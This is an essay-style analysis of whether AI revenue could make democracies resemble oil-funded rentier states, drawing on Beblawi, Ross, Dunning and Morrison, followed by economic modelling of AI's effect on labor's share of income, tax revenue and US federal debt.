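*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) sets out four conditions for a rentier state.

- Rents predominate in the economy. Every economy has some, so this is a matter of judgment.
- The rents come from abroad. A domestic landlord's rent depends on productive tenants who can pay it, whereas foreign rent can sustain a country that produces little else.
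- Only a few people generate the income, and most are involved only in distributing or spending it. A country that lives on tourism doesn't qualify if most of its people work for the money.
- The government is the main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of the workforce. The third also explains why copper can create a rentier state and coffee usually can't, as Ross notes. Farming employs many people, and the export earnings mostly go to private growers and traders.

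Beblawi thinks people who pay almost no tax are therefore "far less demanding in terms of political participation." The rulers were also handing out money. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its value, to give them a stake in the new state. Later, the government allotted each citizen shares in new companies, and people who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them. Foreign firms needed a local agent, and foreigners in many trades needed a citizen to sponsor them in return for a cut. Citizenship became a source of income, and people looked to those above them in the hierarchy for their share.

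Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 book in which Beblawi's essay appeared, distinguished allocation states from production states. A production state lives by taxing the domestic economy, so it needs that economy to grow. An allocation state gets its income from abroad and mainly has to decide how to spend it. Luciani counted a state as an allocation state if about 40 percent or more of its revenue came from oil or other foreign sources and public spending made up a large part of its economy. People in such a state who are unhappy with their share of the money gain more by seeking a favor or a better post than by joining others to demand new institutions. This argument is stronger than the claim that untaxed people don't care about politics, because it holds even if they care a great deal.

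By the time Ross tested the theory statistically, writers were using it to explain almost anything about Middle Eastern politics. Ross sorted their claims into three mechanisms that could all operate at once.

The rentier effect is a government's use of money to keep the public quiet. The government sets taxes low, so people have less reason to ask where the money goes. It spends on patronage, as Mexico's ruling party did during the oil boom of the 1970s. It can also crowd out groups that might organize against it, for instance by ensuring that business people owe their fortunes to the state.

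Under the repression effect, people may want democracy as much as they do anywhere else, but the government uses resource money to pay for soldiers and police who stop them from getting it. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s allowed the government to build up its armed forces and train a special presidential guard.

The modernization effect is that growth from oil doesn't bring the social changes that help produce democracy. In one influential theory, economic growth leads to democracy because it creates an educated public and a workforce with specialized skills, which make people better at organizing and harder to replace. A country can grow rich from oil without many of the teachers, engineers and office workers who demanded political influence elsewhere. This may be the most relevant of the three mechanisms to AI, though it would work differently. Rich countries already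 have an educated public, so the risk is that people's skills stop giving them any leverage.

The tax part of the rentier effect had skeptics from the start. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. But a study of Jordan linked a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by migrant workers during the 1980s to stronger demands for representation.

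### From oil to AI

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this theory to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten those in power, through votes or revolt. A state that lives off its citizens' work builds schools and roads and maintains reliable courts because these make citizens more productive, so they pay more tax. An oil state gets no such return. Drago and Laine argue that a state living off AI wouldn't either, and would gradually stop investing in its people.

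They suggest tracking where state revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied about 12 percent of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies roughly 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The closer a rich country comes to relying on AI for revenue as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, the further the curse has advanced.

The comparison fits Beblawi's definition only loosely, because taxes on domestic AI companies aren't foreign rent and the companies would receive the income before the government did. Still, his third condition would fit uncomfortably well if a few people and many machines produced most of a country's income.

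A state that no longer needs its citizens' work may be more worrying than one that no longer needs their taxes. Oil states have always needed workers to run the wells and ports, soldiers to guard the palace and officials to carry out decisions, and any of them can refuse. In Iran, the shah had spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military. Then, in 1978 and 1979, oil workers went on strike, which cut off the money, and the army eventually declared itself neutral. The shah's regime had hardly needed Iranians' taxes, but it fell because it needed their labor and military service.

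Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over these roles too. They discuss a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s. Oman's rulers built public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea most people stayed desperately poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this for oil states but doubt that it would last, because a government with AI surveillance could spot most threats early, and one with cheap autonomous drones might have little to fear from a crowd.

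*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seizes power or means harm. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people choose them, by voting and buying, and partly because they can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody designed it. A government that orders something monstrous needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some will leak, stall or quit. Each job that AI takes over weakens this check a little, and no single step looks like a loss of freedom. The losses can also compound. Companies that no longer depend on human workers gain money and influence, which they can use to shape the rules, making it harder for voters to correct the course.

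The two works therefore add a good deal to rentier theory, but they also depend on more assumptions. A state could lose most of its wage taxes while AI is still far from able to replace its police and civil service. It would then resemble an oil state, with the checks that oil states still have. The stronger claim holds only if machines can do nearly all the work of governing and using force, and if they obey orders that people would refuse. Whether they obey will depend on who writes their instructions and who can inspect them. Parliaments could use laws to influence both, if they act while they still have the power to.

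### The case that institutions decide

People who put institutions first argue that in a democracy the right to vote doesn't depend on paying taxes. Most countries dropped property requirements for voters long ago, and in 1964 the United States amended its constitution to ban poll taxes as a condition of voting in federal elections. Retired people pay little tax on work, yet politicians fear them, as the attacks on Ansell's pensioner tax showed in Britain. On this view, a government answers to its citizens because they can vote it out, opposition parties want to replace it, and courts can overrule it, all of which remains true when its revenue comes from a different source.

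The separation of voting power from tax payment is also very old. In classical Athens, politicians depended on the support of a poor majority, which used its votes to make the rich pay most of the direct taxes. *A predatory democracy?*, which applies Levi's theory to the city, argues that implicit bargaining between politicians and this majority drove Athens to collect as much revenue as it could.

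Historians have also challenged the fiscal contract in its original case, England. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that the English Crown was already unusually strong, and could already tax heavily, when Parliament took shape in the thirteenth century. On this view, the usual story that weak kings traded away rights because they needed money gets the order of events wrong, since the people demanding rights were already paying taxes. Attending Parliament was a duty, and nobles who stayed away without the king's permission faced penalties. The king ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind the people at home. He also made the communities pay the representatives' costs, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service.

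In France, local groups were strong enough to bargain hard over taxes, but national government was never organized around representation. Boucoyannis also points out that the most famous demand for representation in return for taxes, made by the American colonists, led to a revolution rather than a bargain.

This is a serious problem for the view that poor, weak governments naturally become democratic, but less of one for the worry about AI. Boucoyannis distinguishes how representative institutions begin from how they develop, and allows that bargaining may be crucial later, when institutions survive or decay and new groups gain rights. Rich democracies are at that later stage now. Boucoyannis also gives taxation a large role, especially taxation of the powerful. Parliament lasted because the Crown taxed the nobility, which gave nobles a reason to attend and defend the place where taxes were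 set. The modern equivalent would be a state strong enough to tax the owners of AI companies. That might well keep a parliament important, but it wouldn't ensure that the parliament served everyone else. In the thirteenth century, the representatives of the towns and counties merely agreed to what the king and nobles had already decided.

### How rents might help a democracy

Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) goes further and argues that rents can make democracy more likely. In a very unequal country, the majority can vote to tax the rich and spend the money on itself, which gives the rich a motive to support a coup. If oil pays for the spending, the majority has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. Dunning recognizes that oil also has the opposite effect, because whoever controls the state controls the oil money, which makes seizing power more tempting.

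A much simpler version of Dunning's model shows how the two forces compare. Suppose voters want a certain amount of public spending. Rents pay for as much of it as they can, and a proportional income tax covers the rest. After a coup, the rich would pay no tax and keep some fraction of the rents.

gain from a coup = rich people's share of income × (spending − rents) + fraction of rents they could keep × rents

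Once rents exceed spending, the tax is zero and only the second part remains. The table assumes spending of $200 billion.

| | Gain from a coup with no rents | With rents of $150 billion | With rents of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich receive 60% of income and could keep 20% of rents | $120 billion | $60 billion | $80 billion |
| Rich receive 30% of income and could keep 50% of rents | $60 billion | $90 billion | $200 billion |

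In the unequal country, moderate rents halve the reward for overthrowing democracy. In the more equal one they raise it, because the rich had less tax to escape and stand to capture more of the oil money. Very large rents are riskier in both countries (last column). Taxes on the rich can't fall below zero, so once they reach it, extra rents only increase the reward. Dunning likewise expects rents to favor democracy where the rest of the economy is very unequal and the country isn't overwhelmingly dependent on the resource. Venezuela, one of the main cases, held competitive elections for decades after 1958 while oil covered much of the budget, and its democracy came under strain when oil income fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

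AI could bring both great inequality and new public revenue, but Dunning's argument would suit a state that already owned a large share of AI capital much better than one that had to keep taking a share of the profits from powerful owners. Oil revenue reassures the rich because it doesn't come from them. If the richest people in a country own its AI companies, and the state lives by taxing those companies, the new revenue is exactly the taxation they fear. Even if the state owned the capital, the sums could be so large that control of them would matter more to the rich than the tax relief.

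Kevin Morrison argues more generally in "Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability" (2009) that non-tax revenue of any kind, including foreign aid and profits from state companies, helps whatever regime is already in place. In his account, governments use the money to buy off the people most likely to overthrow them, by taxing the rich less in a democracy and spending more on the poor in a dictatorship. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* (2004) also finds that oil makes regimes last longer, and that repression doesn't explain why.

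Morrison and Dunning disagree about established democracies. Dunning thinks some will fall because the money makes a coup worthwhile, while Morrison expects them to become more secure. If Morrison is right, citizens of a country that is democratic when AI revenue arrives have less to worry about than Drago and Laine suggest, and citizens of a dictatorship have more. A stable government with plenty of money can also put off changes that voters have wanted for years, and the regime may be in trouble if the money runs out.

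### What each side says to the other

The strongest reply from the fiscal side is that institutions don't enforce themselves. A vote removes a government only if the losers leave, and they usually leave because officials, soldiers and the public would stop cooperating if they stayed. Morrison's reassuring account of dictatorships has the same weakness. In that account, dictators spend on the poor because they fear revolt, so a ruler whose machines could put down any revolt would have less reason to be generous. Every oil state that Dunning and Morrison studied still needed human soldiers and officials, so their findings are limited evidence about a state that didn't.

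Institutions also depend on organizations, many of which grew out of work. Levi thinks that citizens develop shared principles about what government owes them partly through groups such as unions, political parties and parent-teacher associations. In the United States, union membership in the private sector fell from over 35 percent of workers in 1954 to 6.4 percent in 2016, well before AI could have had much effect. If jobs disappear, unions will too, and parties that unions founded or funded will lose much of their base. The result would be close to what Ross describes in oil states, except that independent groups would decline after forming rather than fail to form at all.

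The other side can answer that American democracy survived most of that decline in union membership, and that people organize around many things besides their jobs, including religion, neighborhoods, and the pensions and benefits they receive. Someone whose whole income comes from the state has a large stake in who runs it. Luciani expected people in that position to seek favors, but that behavior is partly a result of how Gulf rulers hand out money. If a law gives everyone the same payment, nobody can get a larger one as a private favor, so people who want more have to campaign for a higher rate for everyone.

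Defenders of institutions also think their opponents wrongly assume that a state's source of revenue determines how it is governed. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. The Belfer Center (2026) cites the Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, who argues that the Gulf states' economies are now "post-oil and post-rentier", though these states have not become more democratic as a result. Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian example and name good institutions as one of the two ways out of the curse, but they don't think many countries have institutions that good or could build them in the time available.

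Both sides expect strong democracies to cope better than weak ones, and neither expects a dictatorship to be very accountable to people it no longer needs. They disagree most about the countries in between, and about whether even strong democracies would stay accountable once a government could replace its soldiers and officials as well as its taxpayers.

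## Whether AI will lower labor's share of income

American workers received 52.8 percent of what businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest labor share in a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) series that starts in 1947. Much of the decline came before AI could do a lot of paid work, so the record low doesn't establish whether AI will lower the share further, or by how much.

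### The record since 1950

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the labor share stayed between 60 and 65 percent for half a century after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives BLS figures of 63.9 percent for early 2000 and 53.7 percent for early 2026. ITIF relies on a long-run average, which doesn't show how much of the decline came after 2000.

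Labor's share of income probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labor costs, the labor cost of one unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. The labor share is unit labor cost divided by the price of output, so it fell unless prices fell at least as fast.

Economists disagree about whether labor's share of income has fallen worldwide. Brent Neiman, who helped document the global decline, found labor shares well below their historical values in Germany, Japan, China and India as well as the United States. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the global share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, much less than the American drop. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) argue that some of the foreign decline comes from inconsistent statistics,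 because many countries count self-employed people and housing as part of the corporate sector and the United States mostly doesn't. When they measured the major economies consistently, only the American share had clearly fallen.

### How measurement changes the picture

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports the lowest figure in the news, with employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. It also reports that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower than the BLS one and excludes all self-employment income.

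BLS includes the self-employed in labor's share by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Suppose a consultant clears $150,000 from 2,000 hours of work, and employees in the sector average $45 an hour. BLS counts $90,000 as labor income and the other $60,000 as capital income, though the consultant's only capital may be a laptop. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that assumptions of this kind accounted for about a third of the decline in labor's share in the United States up to then.

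Depreciation has a larger effect on labor's share as companies buy more computers. Suppose a firm has $100,000 left after paying suppliers, of which $60,000 goes to workers, $10,000 replaces worn-out equipment and $30,000 goes to the owners. Labor gets 60 percent of the gross amount, or 67 percent after depreciation. If the firm switches to equipment that ages faster, workers might get $54,000, replacements cost $20,000 and the owners keep $26,000. Labor's gross share has then dropped by six points, but its net share has risen slightly, and the owners also get less. *Is labour's share of income really declining?* (Bunker 2015) describes work by the government economist Benjamin Bridgman that challenged the usual account of a falling labor share partly on these grounds. AI chips last only a few years, so the gap between gross and net shares may well widen.

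Housing distorts many international comparisons of labor's share, because national accounts treat homeowners as renting their homes to themselves and count that rent as capital income. But housing can't explain the record low in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which excludes owner-occupied homes, according to the notes to *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Stock pay can also make labor's share look smaller than it is. National accounts generally record it when shares vest or workers exercise options, so they omit stock a company has promised but not yet delivered. If an engineer's $100,000 of vested shares later rise to $1 million, the $900,000 increase is a capital gain, which national income excludes. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan (2023) found that fuller accounting for stock pay removes a substantial part of the measured decline in labor's share since the 1980s.

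In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, also for ITIF, Long (2026) objects that wages and salaries are only one component of national income. The objection is fair for series that count only wages, but the BLS measure already includes benefits and employers' contributions. Barr seems about right that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, and that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

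### When machines become plentiful

Economists summarize how easily firms can swap machines for people with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by using half a percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 2 percent more, it is 2. Writing *s* for the elasticity, the standard model gives

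capital income ÷ labor income = constant × (capital ÷ labor)^((*s* − 1)/*s*)

Accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income when *s* is below one, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it when *s* is above one. In the table, labor's share starts at 60 percent, and the number of machines grows while what they can do stays the same.

| Elasticity | Labor share with 4 times the capital per worker | Labor share with 100 times |
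|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 13% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 0.5, quadrupling the number of machines cuts the return on each one by 87 percent. Their owners' total income halves, and wages double. If the elasticity is 2, the return on each machine falls by only 30 percent, so the owners' total income nearly triples. Wages rise by 40 percent, but output almost doubles, so labor's share shrinks.

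Most estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below one. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital was not highly substitutable for labor in the American economy. The essay also argues from history that if machines could already replace workers freely, they could build more machines without being limited by a shortage of labor, and each improvement in technology would permanently speed up growth. Rich economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

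Neiman's evidence, by contrast, suggests that firms were replacing workers with machines, because labor shares generally fell most where computing and communications equipment got cheaper fastest. Both findings can be right if cheap computers not only added to the stock of existing machines but also let firms automate work that only people could do before. The formula above doesn't account for this second effect.

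### Automation and new work

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, some of which machines can do. In their model, automation moves a task from workers to machines and always lowers the labor share. Total demand for labor can still rise if the cost savings create enough demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks for workers raise the labor share. For example, spreadsheets took over much of bookkeepers' arithmetic, but they also made it practical to employ financial analysts who test dozens of budgets in an afternoon.

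In a 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how automation and new tasks affected the demand for labor in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about half a percent a year, and new tasks added about as much back. Over the next thirty years, automation reduced it by 0.7 percent a year, while new tasks added only 0.35 percent. On this account, the labor share was stable in the earlier period because two large effects happened to cancel out.

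David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles didn't exist in 1940. This growth in new kinds of work is reassuring only if people keep learning new tasks faster than AI does.

### Will the share go to zero?

Trammell and Patel think AI will lower labor's share of income once robots and AI can do all the work. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own every oasis. If the owners keep digging new wells, the price of water eventually falls so far that they earn less in total, because people need only so much water. Capital has behaved like water because it needs workers, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that can swing the hammers themselves would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 percent. Trammell and Patel make no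 claim about when this would happen.

They also acknowledge that the labor share could rise instead if people remain necessary for some important goods and services, because an abundance of everything else would make those people's work more valuable.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this possibility into a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Machines take over an ever larger fraction of tasks, but no task can easily stand in for another, so the elasticity between tasks is below one. With an elasticity of 0.5, their model reduces to

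labor income ÷ capital income = (human tasks ÷ automated tasks)² × (machines ÷ workers)

where one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker would.

1. Suppose machines do two-thirds of all tasks and there are six of them per worker. The ratio is (1/2)² × 6 = 1.5, which gives labor 60 percent of income.
2. Automation then spreads to four-fifths of tasks. With the same number of machines, the ratio falls to (1/4)² × 6 = 0.375, and the labor share drops to 27 percent.
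3. Firms go on building machines until there are 24 per worker. The ratio returns to 1.5 and the labor share to 60 percent, even though people now do only a fifth of the tasks.

In step 3, automated work has become so cheap that people spend relatively little on it, and most of the money goes to whatever remains scarce. In farming, for example, machines took over most of the work, food became cheap, and agriculture shrank to about 1 percent of the American economy, so tractor owners never received most of the nation's income. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, capital's share of income can settle permanently below 100 percent.

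Between steps 2 and 3 the labor share is less than half its old level, and a government would have to get through that period even if the share later recovered. The recovery also depends on people always having some essential task left to do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) examines that condition, where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for existing machines, but they collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks get and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before machines reach that limit if automation outpaces the building of machines, as in step 2.

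Restrepo's more recent *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work and examines what work people would still do. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, but in the long run no job can pay more than the cost of the computing power needed to do it. Labor's share of income approaches zero because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't. Wages need not be low, but they stop growing as fast as the economy.

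Korinek and Lockwood concede the common objection that people will always pay for human company, care and performance, however good the machines are. How much this props up labor's share depends on how much of their income the owners of capital spend. If they consume 40 percent of the economy's output and reinvest the rest in machines, and 30 percent of consumption pays for human work, the labor share is 12 percent. That is well above zero but too low to support anything like today's payroll taxes.

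In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replied to Trammell and Patel by trying to separate the parts of their argument, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear slows the shift of income away from labor, since owners who replace their chips every few years have less left over to build more, but it can't stop the shift. As long as the machines earn comfortably more than they cost to replace, labor's share of net output goes to zero if its share of gross output does.

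Nearly everyone in the theoretical dispute accepts that labor's share of income would approach zero if machines could do every essential task and firms could build them without limit. The dispute is over whether machines will take over the last tasks that people still do. Economic history is a poor guide to that question because no past technology came close to doing every essential task.

### Has AI already moved wages, profits or jobs?

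The steepest recent drop in the labor share came mostly from prices rising faster than pay, a more ordinary cause than AI. The share changes by roughly the growth in hourly pay, minus growth in productivity, minus growth in the price of what businesses sell. In its first estimate for the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported annual growth rates of 2.7 percent for pay, 1.4 percent for productivity and 7.0 percent for prices. The share was therefore falling at an annual rate of 5.7 percent, or about 0.8 percentage points in the quarter. Three-quarters of that drop would have happened even without productivity growth.

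Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the long divergence between pay and profits largely predate AI and came from ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. The BLS data fit this view. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent in the year to mid-2026, about the same as its average since 1947. It grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, at 3.6 percent, but quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6 percent in the fourth.

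Economists at the New York Fed also see little new in the latest decline in labor's share, which they compare with earlier ones in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). According to S&P Global's (2026) summary of the work, the latest decline resembles earlier ones, and the same forces within industries drove it. Richard Audoly, one of the economists, said the share seems to be coming down in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be concentrated where firms use it most.

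Corporate earnings rose by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while nominal GDP rose by 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). From 2019 to mid-2026, profits rose by 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in information, but also by 292 percent in chemicals, which are largely drugs, and 590 percent in fossil fuels, according to Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). AI has probably contributed to the first two increases. But a chipmaker that profits from selling equipment for data centers lowers the national labor share without replacing any workers, and those profits could shrink if the building boom ended.

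Direct evidence on jobs is thinner, and the best-known studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems could do much less. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers held steady, and pay had barely changed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible, since firms can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay.

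The economy-wide figures for 2026 look more like a hiring slowdown than mass displacement. Hours worked grew by 0.2 percent in the year to mid-2026, while output grew by 2.5 percent. Yet International Business Times reported in early December that weekly unemployment claims had fallen to their lowest level in decades.

### What would tell the forecasts apart

If oil prices and chip profits explain the recent decline in labor's share, it should recover somewhat when oil gets cheaper or data-center construction slows. If the share keeps falling after both have happened, and falls most in industries that use AI heavily, that would be much better evidence of displacement. The figures should exclude depreciation, because otherwise the value AI equipment loses as it ages will be counted as income for its owners, and this equipment ages fast.

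Pay in exposed occupations, along with employment, can help show whether AI is replacing routine tasks or whole jobs. If AI takes over routine tasks and leaves people with scarcer, more valuable ones, experienced programmers and accountants should earn more even as firms employ fewer of them. Falling pay for experienced workers would suggest that AI can substitute for them across the whole job. The historical pattern would also be less likely to hold if new kinds of work appeared and firms gave most of them to AI from the start.

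AI's share of total spending is a more direct test of the disagreement between Trammell and Patel's forecast and the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. If human work is still the bottleneck, that share should eventually level off or fall as AI services get cheaper. If machines can replace people almost everywhere, the share should keep rising despite the lower prices, and the return on new machines should stay high however many firms build. An early boom could produce the same pattern for several years, so the test requires data from a longer period.

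Unless total pay falls, labor's share of income can fall no faster than output grows. Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario in which productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year for thirty years and owners of capital receive all of the gain. The economy ends up about 35 percent larger than it otherwise would, which would reduce a labor share of 60 percent to about 45. For the share to fall from today's 53 percent to 10 percent with total pay unchanged, output would have to grow more than fivefold. That takes 68 years at 2.5 percent annual growth and less than 18 at 10 percent, so a rapid fall in labor's share toward zero would come with either very fast economic growth or a steep drop in total pay.

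## How much revenue is lost when income moves from wages to capital

When income moves from workers to owners of capital, the earlier formula for revenue relative to GDP implies a yearly loss for an economy of a given size:

loss as a share of GDP = (effective tax rate on labor − effective tax rate on capital) × fall in the labor share

Dynan and colleagues put the average tax rate for the richest fifth of American households at 25.9 percent and estimate a 15 percent rate for capital income from AI. At those rates, if the labor share fell from 60 to 50 percent of GDP, a tenth of GDP would be taxed at a rate 10.9 percentage points lower. The lost revenue would be about 1.1 percent of GDP, or around $330 billion a year for the United States today.

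Economic growth can replace the lost dollars of revenue. At these rates the government would collect 21.5 percent of GDP before the shift and just under 20.5 percent after it, so the economy would have to be 5.3 percent larger to raise the same revenue. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would achieve that in ten years. Actual federal revenue is nearer 17 percent of GDP, and offsetting the same loss from that smaller total would take growth of about 7 percent. Either way, revenue would still be 1.1 percent of GDP lower than with the old labor share.

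The same ten-point fall in labor's share, at the same tax rates, can lower or raise revenue depending on how much the economy grows. If AI replaces workers and the economy stays the same size, revenue falls by 5 percent. If total pay stays the same and capital income grows until labor's share is down to 50 percent, the economy becomes 20 percent larger and revenue rises by 14 percent.

The result depends just as much on the kind of capital income that replaces the wages. The table uses the components of Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent rate.

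| What replaces the wages | Tax rate | Effect of a ten-point fall on revenue, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal returns on new investment | 10% | −1.6 |
| An even mix, after evasion | 15% | −1.1 |
| Rents and returns on existing assets, before evasion | 28% | +0.2 |

The labor rate is uncertain too. The average household pays 20.6 percent of its income in federal tax, and at that rate a ten-point shift reduces federal revenue by only about 0.6 percent of GDP. The 25.9 percent figure fits better if AI mostly replaces well-paid people. It may be too low for them, because it is an average over all their income, including lightly taxed capital income.

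*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, models the American economy to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. At the tax rates above, the lower labor share would reduce revenue by 1.6 percent of GDP, but seven months of growth at 15 percent a year would make up the lost dollars. The harder budget problem might be unemployment, which reaches nearly one in five cognitive workers.

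### Thirty years of federal debt

Dynan and colleagues ask how AI would affect US federal debt over thirty years under current policy. They start from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add faster growth in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, so these scenarios cover only gains beyond that.

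| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer people working | Who gets the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | – | 175 |
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 16% | 136 |
| 2. More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 16% | 126 |
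| 3. Job losses, new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 16% | 126 |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, from capital only | 35% | 126 |
| Variant of 4 | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 35% | 81 |

Debt falls further when the gains go to the richest fifth than when everyone shares them, because the rich pay a higher average tax rate. Iselin and Nunn likewise find that revenue rises if AI makes wages more unequal. Adding job losses doesn't change the debt figure in the third scenario, mostly because Dynan and colleagues assume that more work from other people makes up for the 3 million who are out of a job at any time, and because they leave out the extra benefits the unemployed would claim.

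The fourth scenario has twice the growth of the second but ends with the same debt. Dynan and colleagues estimate it by doubling the second scenario's budget effects. The doubling alone would cut debt by 94 percent of GDP. They then reduce the added tax revenue by 42 percent to reflect the lower tax rate on capital, which shrinks the debt reduction to 49 percent of GDP.

The tax difference of 10.9 cents on the dollar applies to a growing amount of income for thirty years. By the end, that income is about 26 percent of GDP, and taxing it at the lower rate costs 2.8 percent of GDP a year. Over the three decades, the losses add up to roughly 42 percent of GDP before interest, most of the 45-point difference between the two results.

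### Why faster growth lowers the debt

In the first scenario, where everyone shares the gains, debt ends up 39 points lower than in CBO's projection. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from the effect of a larger economy on the existing debt, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy.

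Some of this lag comes from the law. After someone retires, their Social Security benefit rises only with prices. Higher incomes also disqualify some people from Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The rest comes from forecasting conventions. CBO's growth scenarios hold Medicare spending fixed for ten years however fast the economy grows. Dynan and colleagues also let discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for things like defense, research and transportation, rise only with inflation during the first decade. In their projection, this category shrinks by about a quarter relative to the economy, from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

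If Congress raised spending enough to prevent all of this, the improvement would shrink from 39 points to about 9, and debt would still reach around 166 percent of GDP. The fourth scenario would fare worse, because doubling the growth roughly doubles the contribution from lagging spending to between 50 and 60 points, enough to account for the entire 49-point improvement. On this rough reckoning, if capital received all the gains and spending kept pace with GDP, a generation of much faster growth would leave the debt about where it would have been without it. Bastani and colleagues' European model gives a similar result, with growth widening the deficit when public services kept up with demand.

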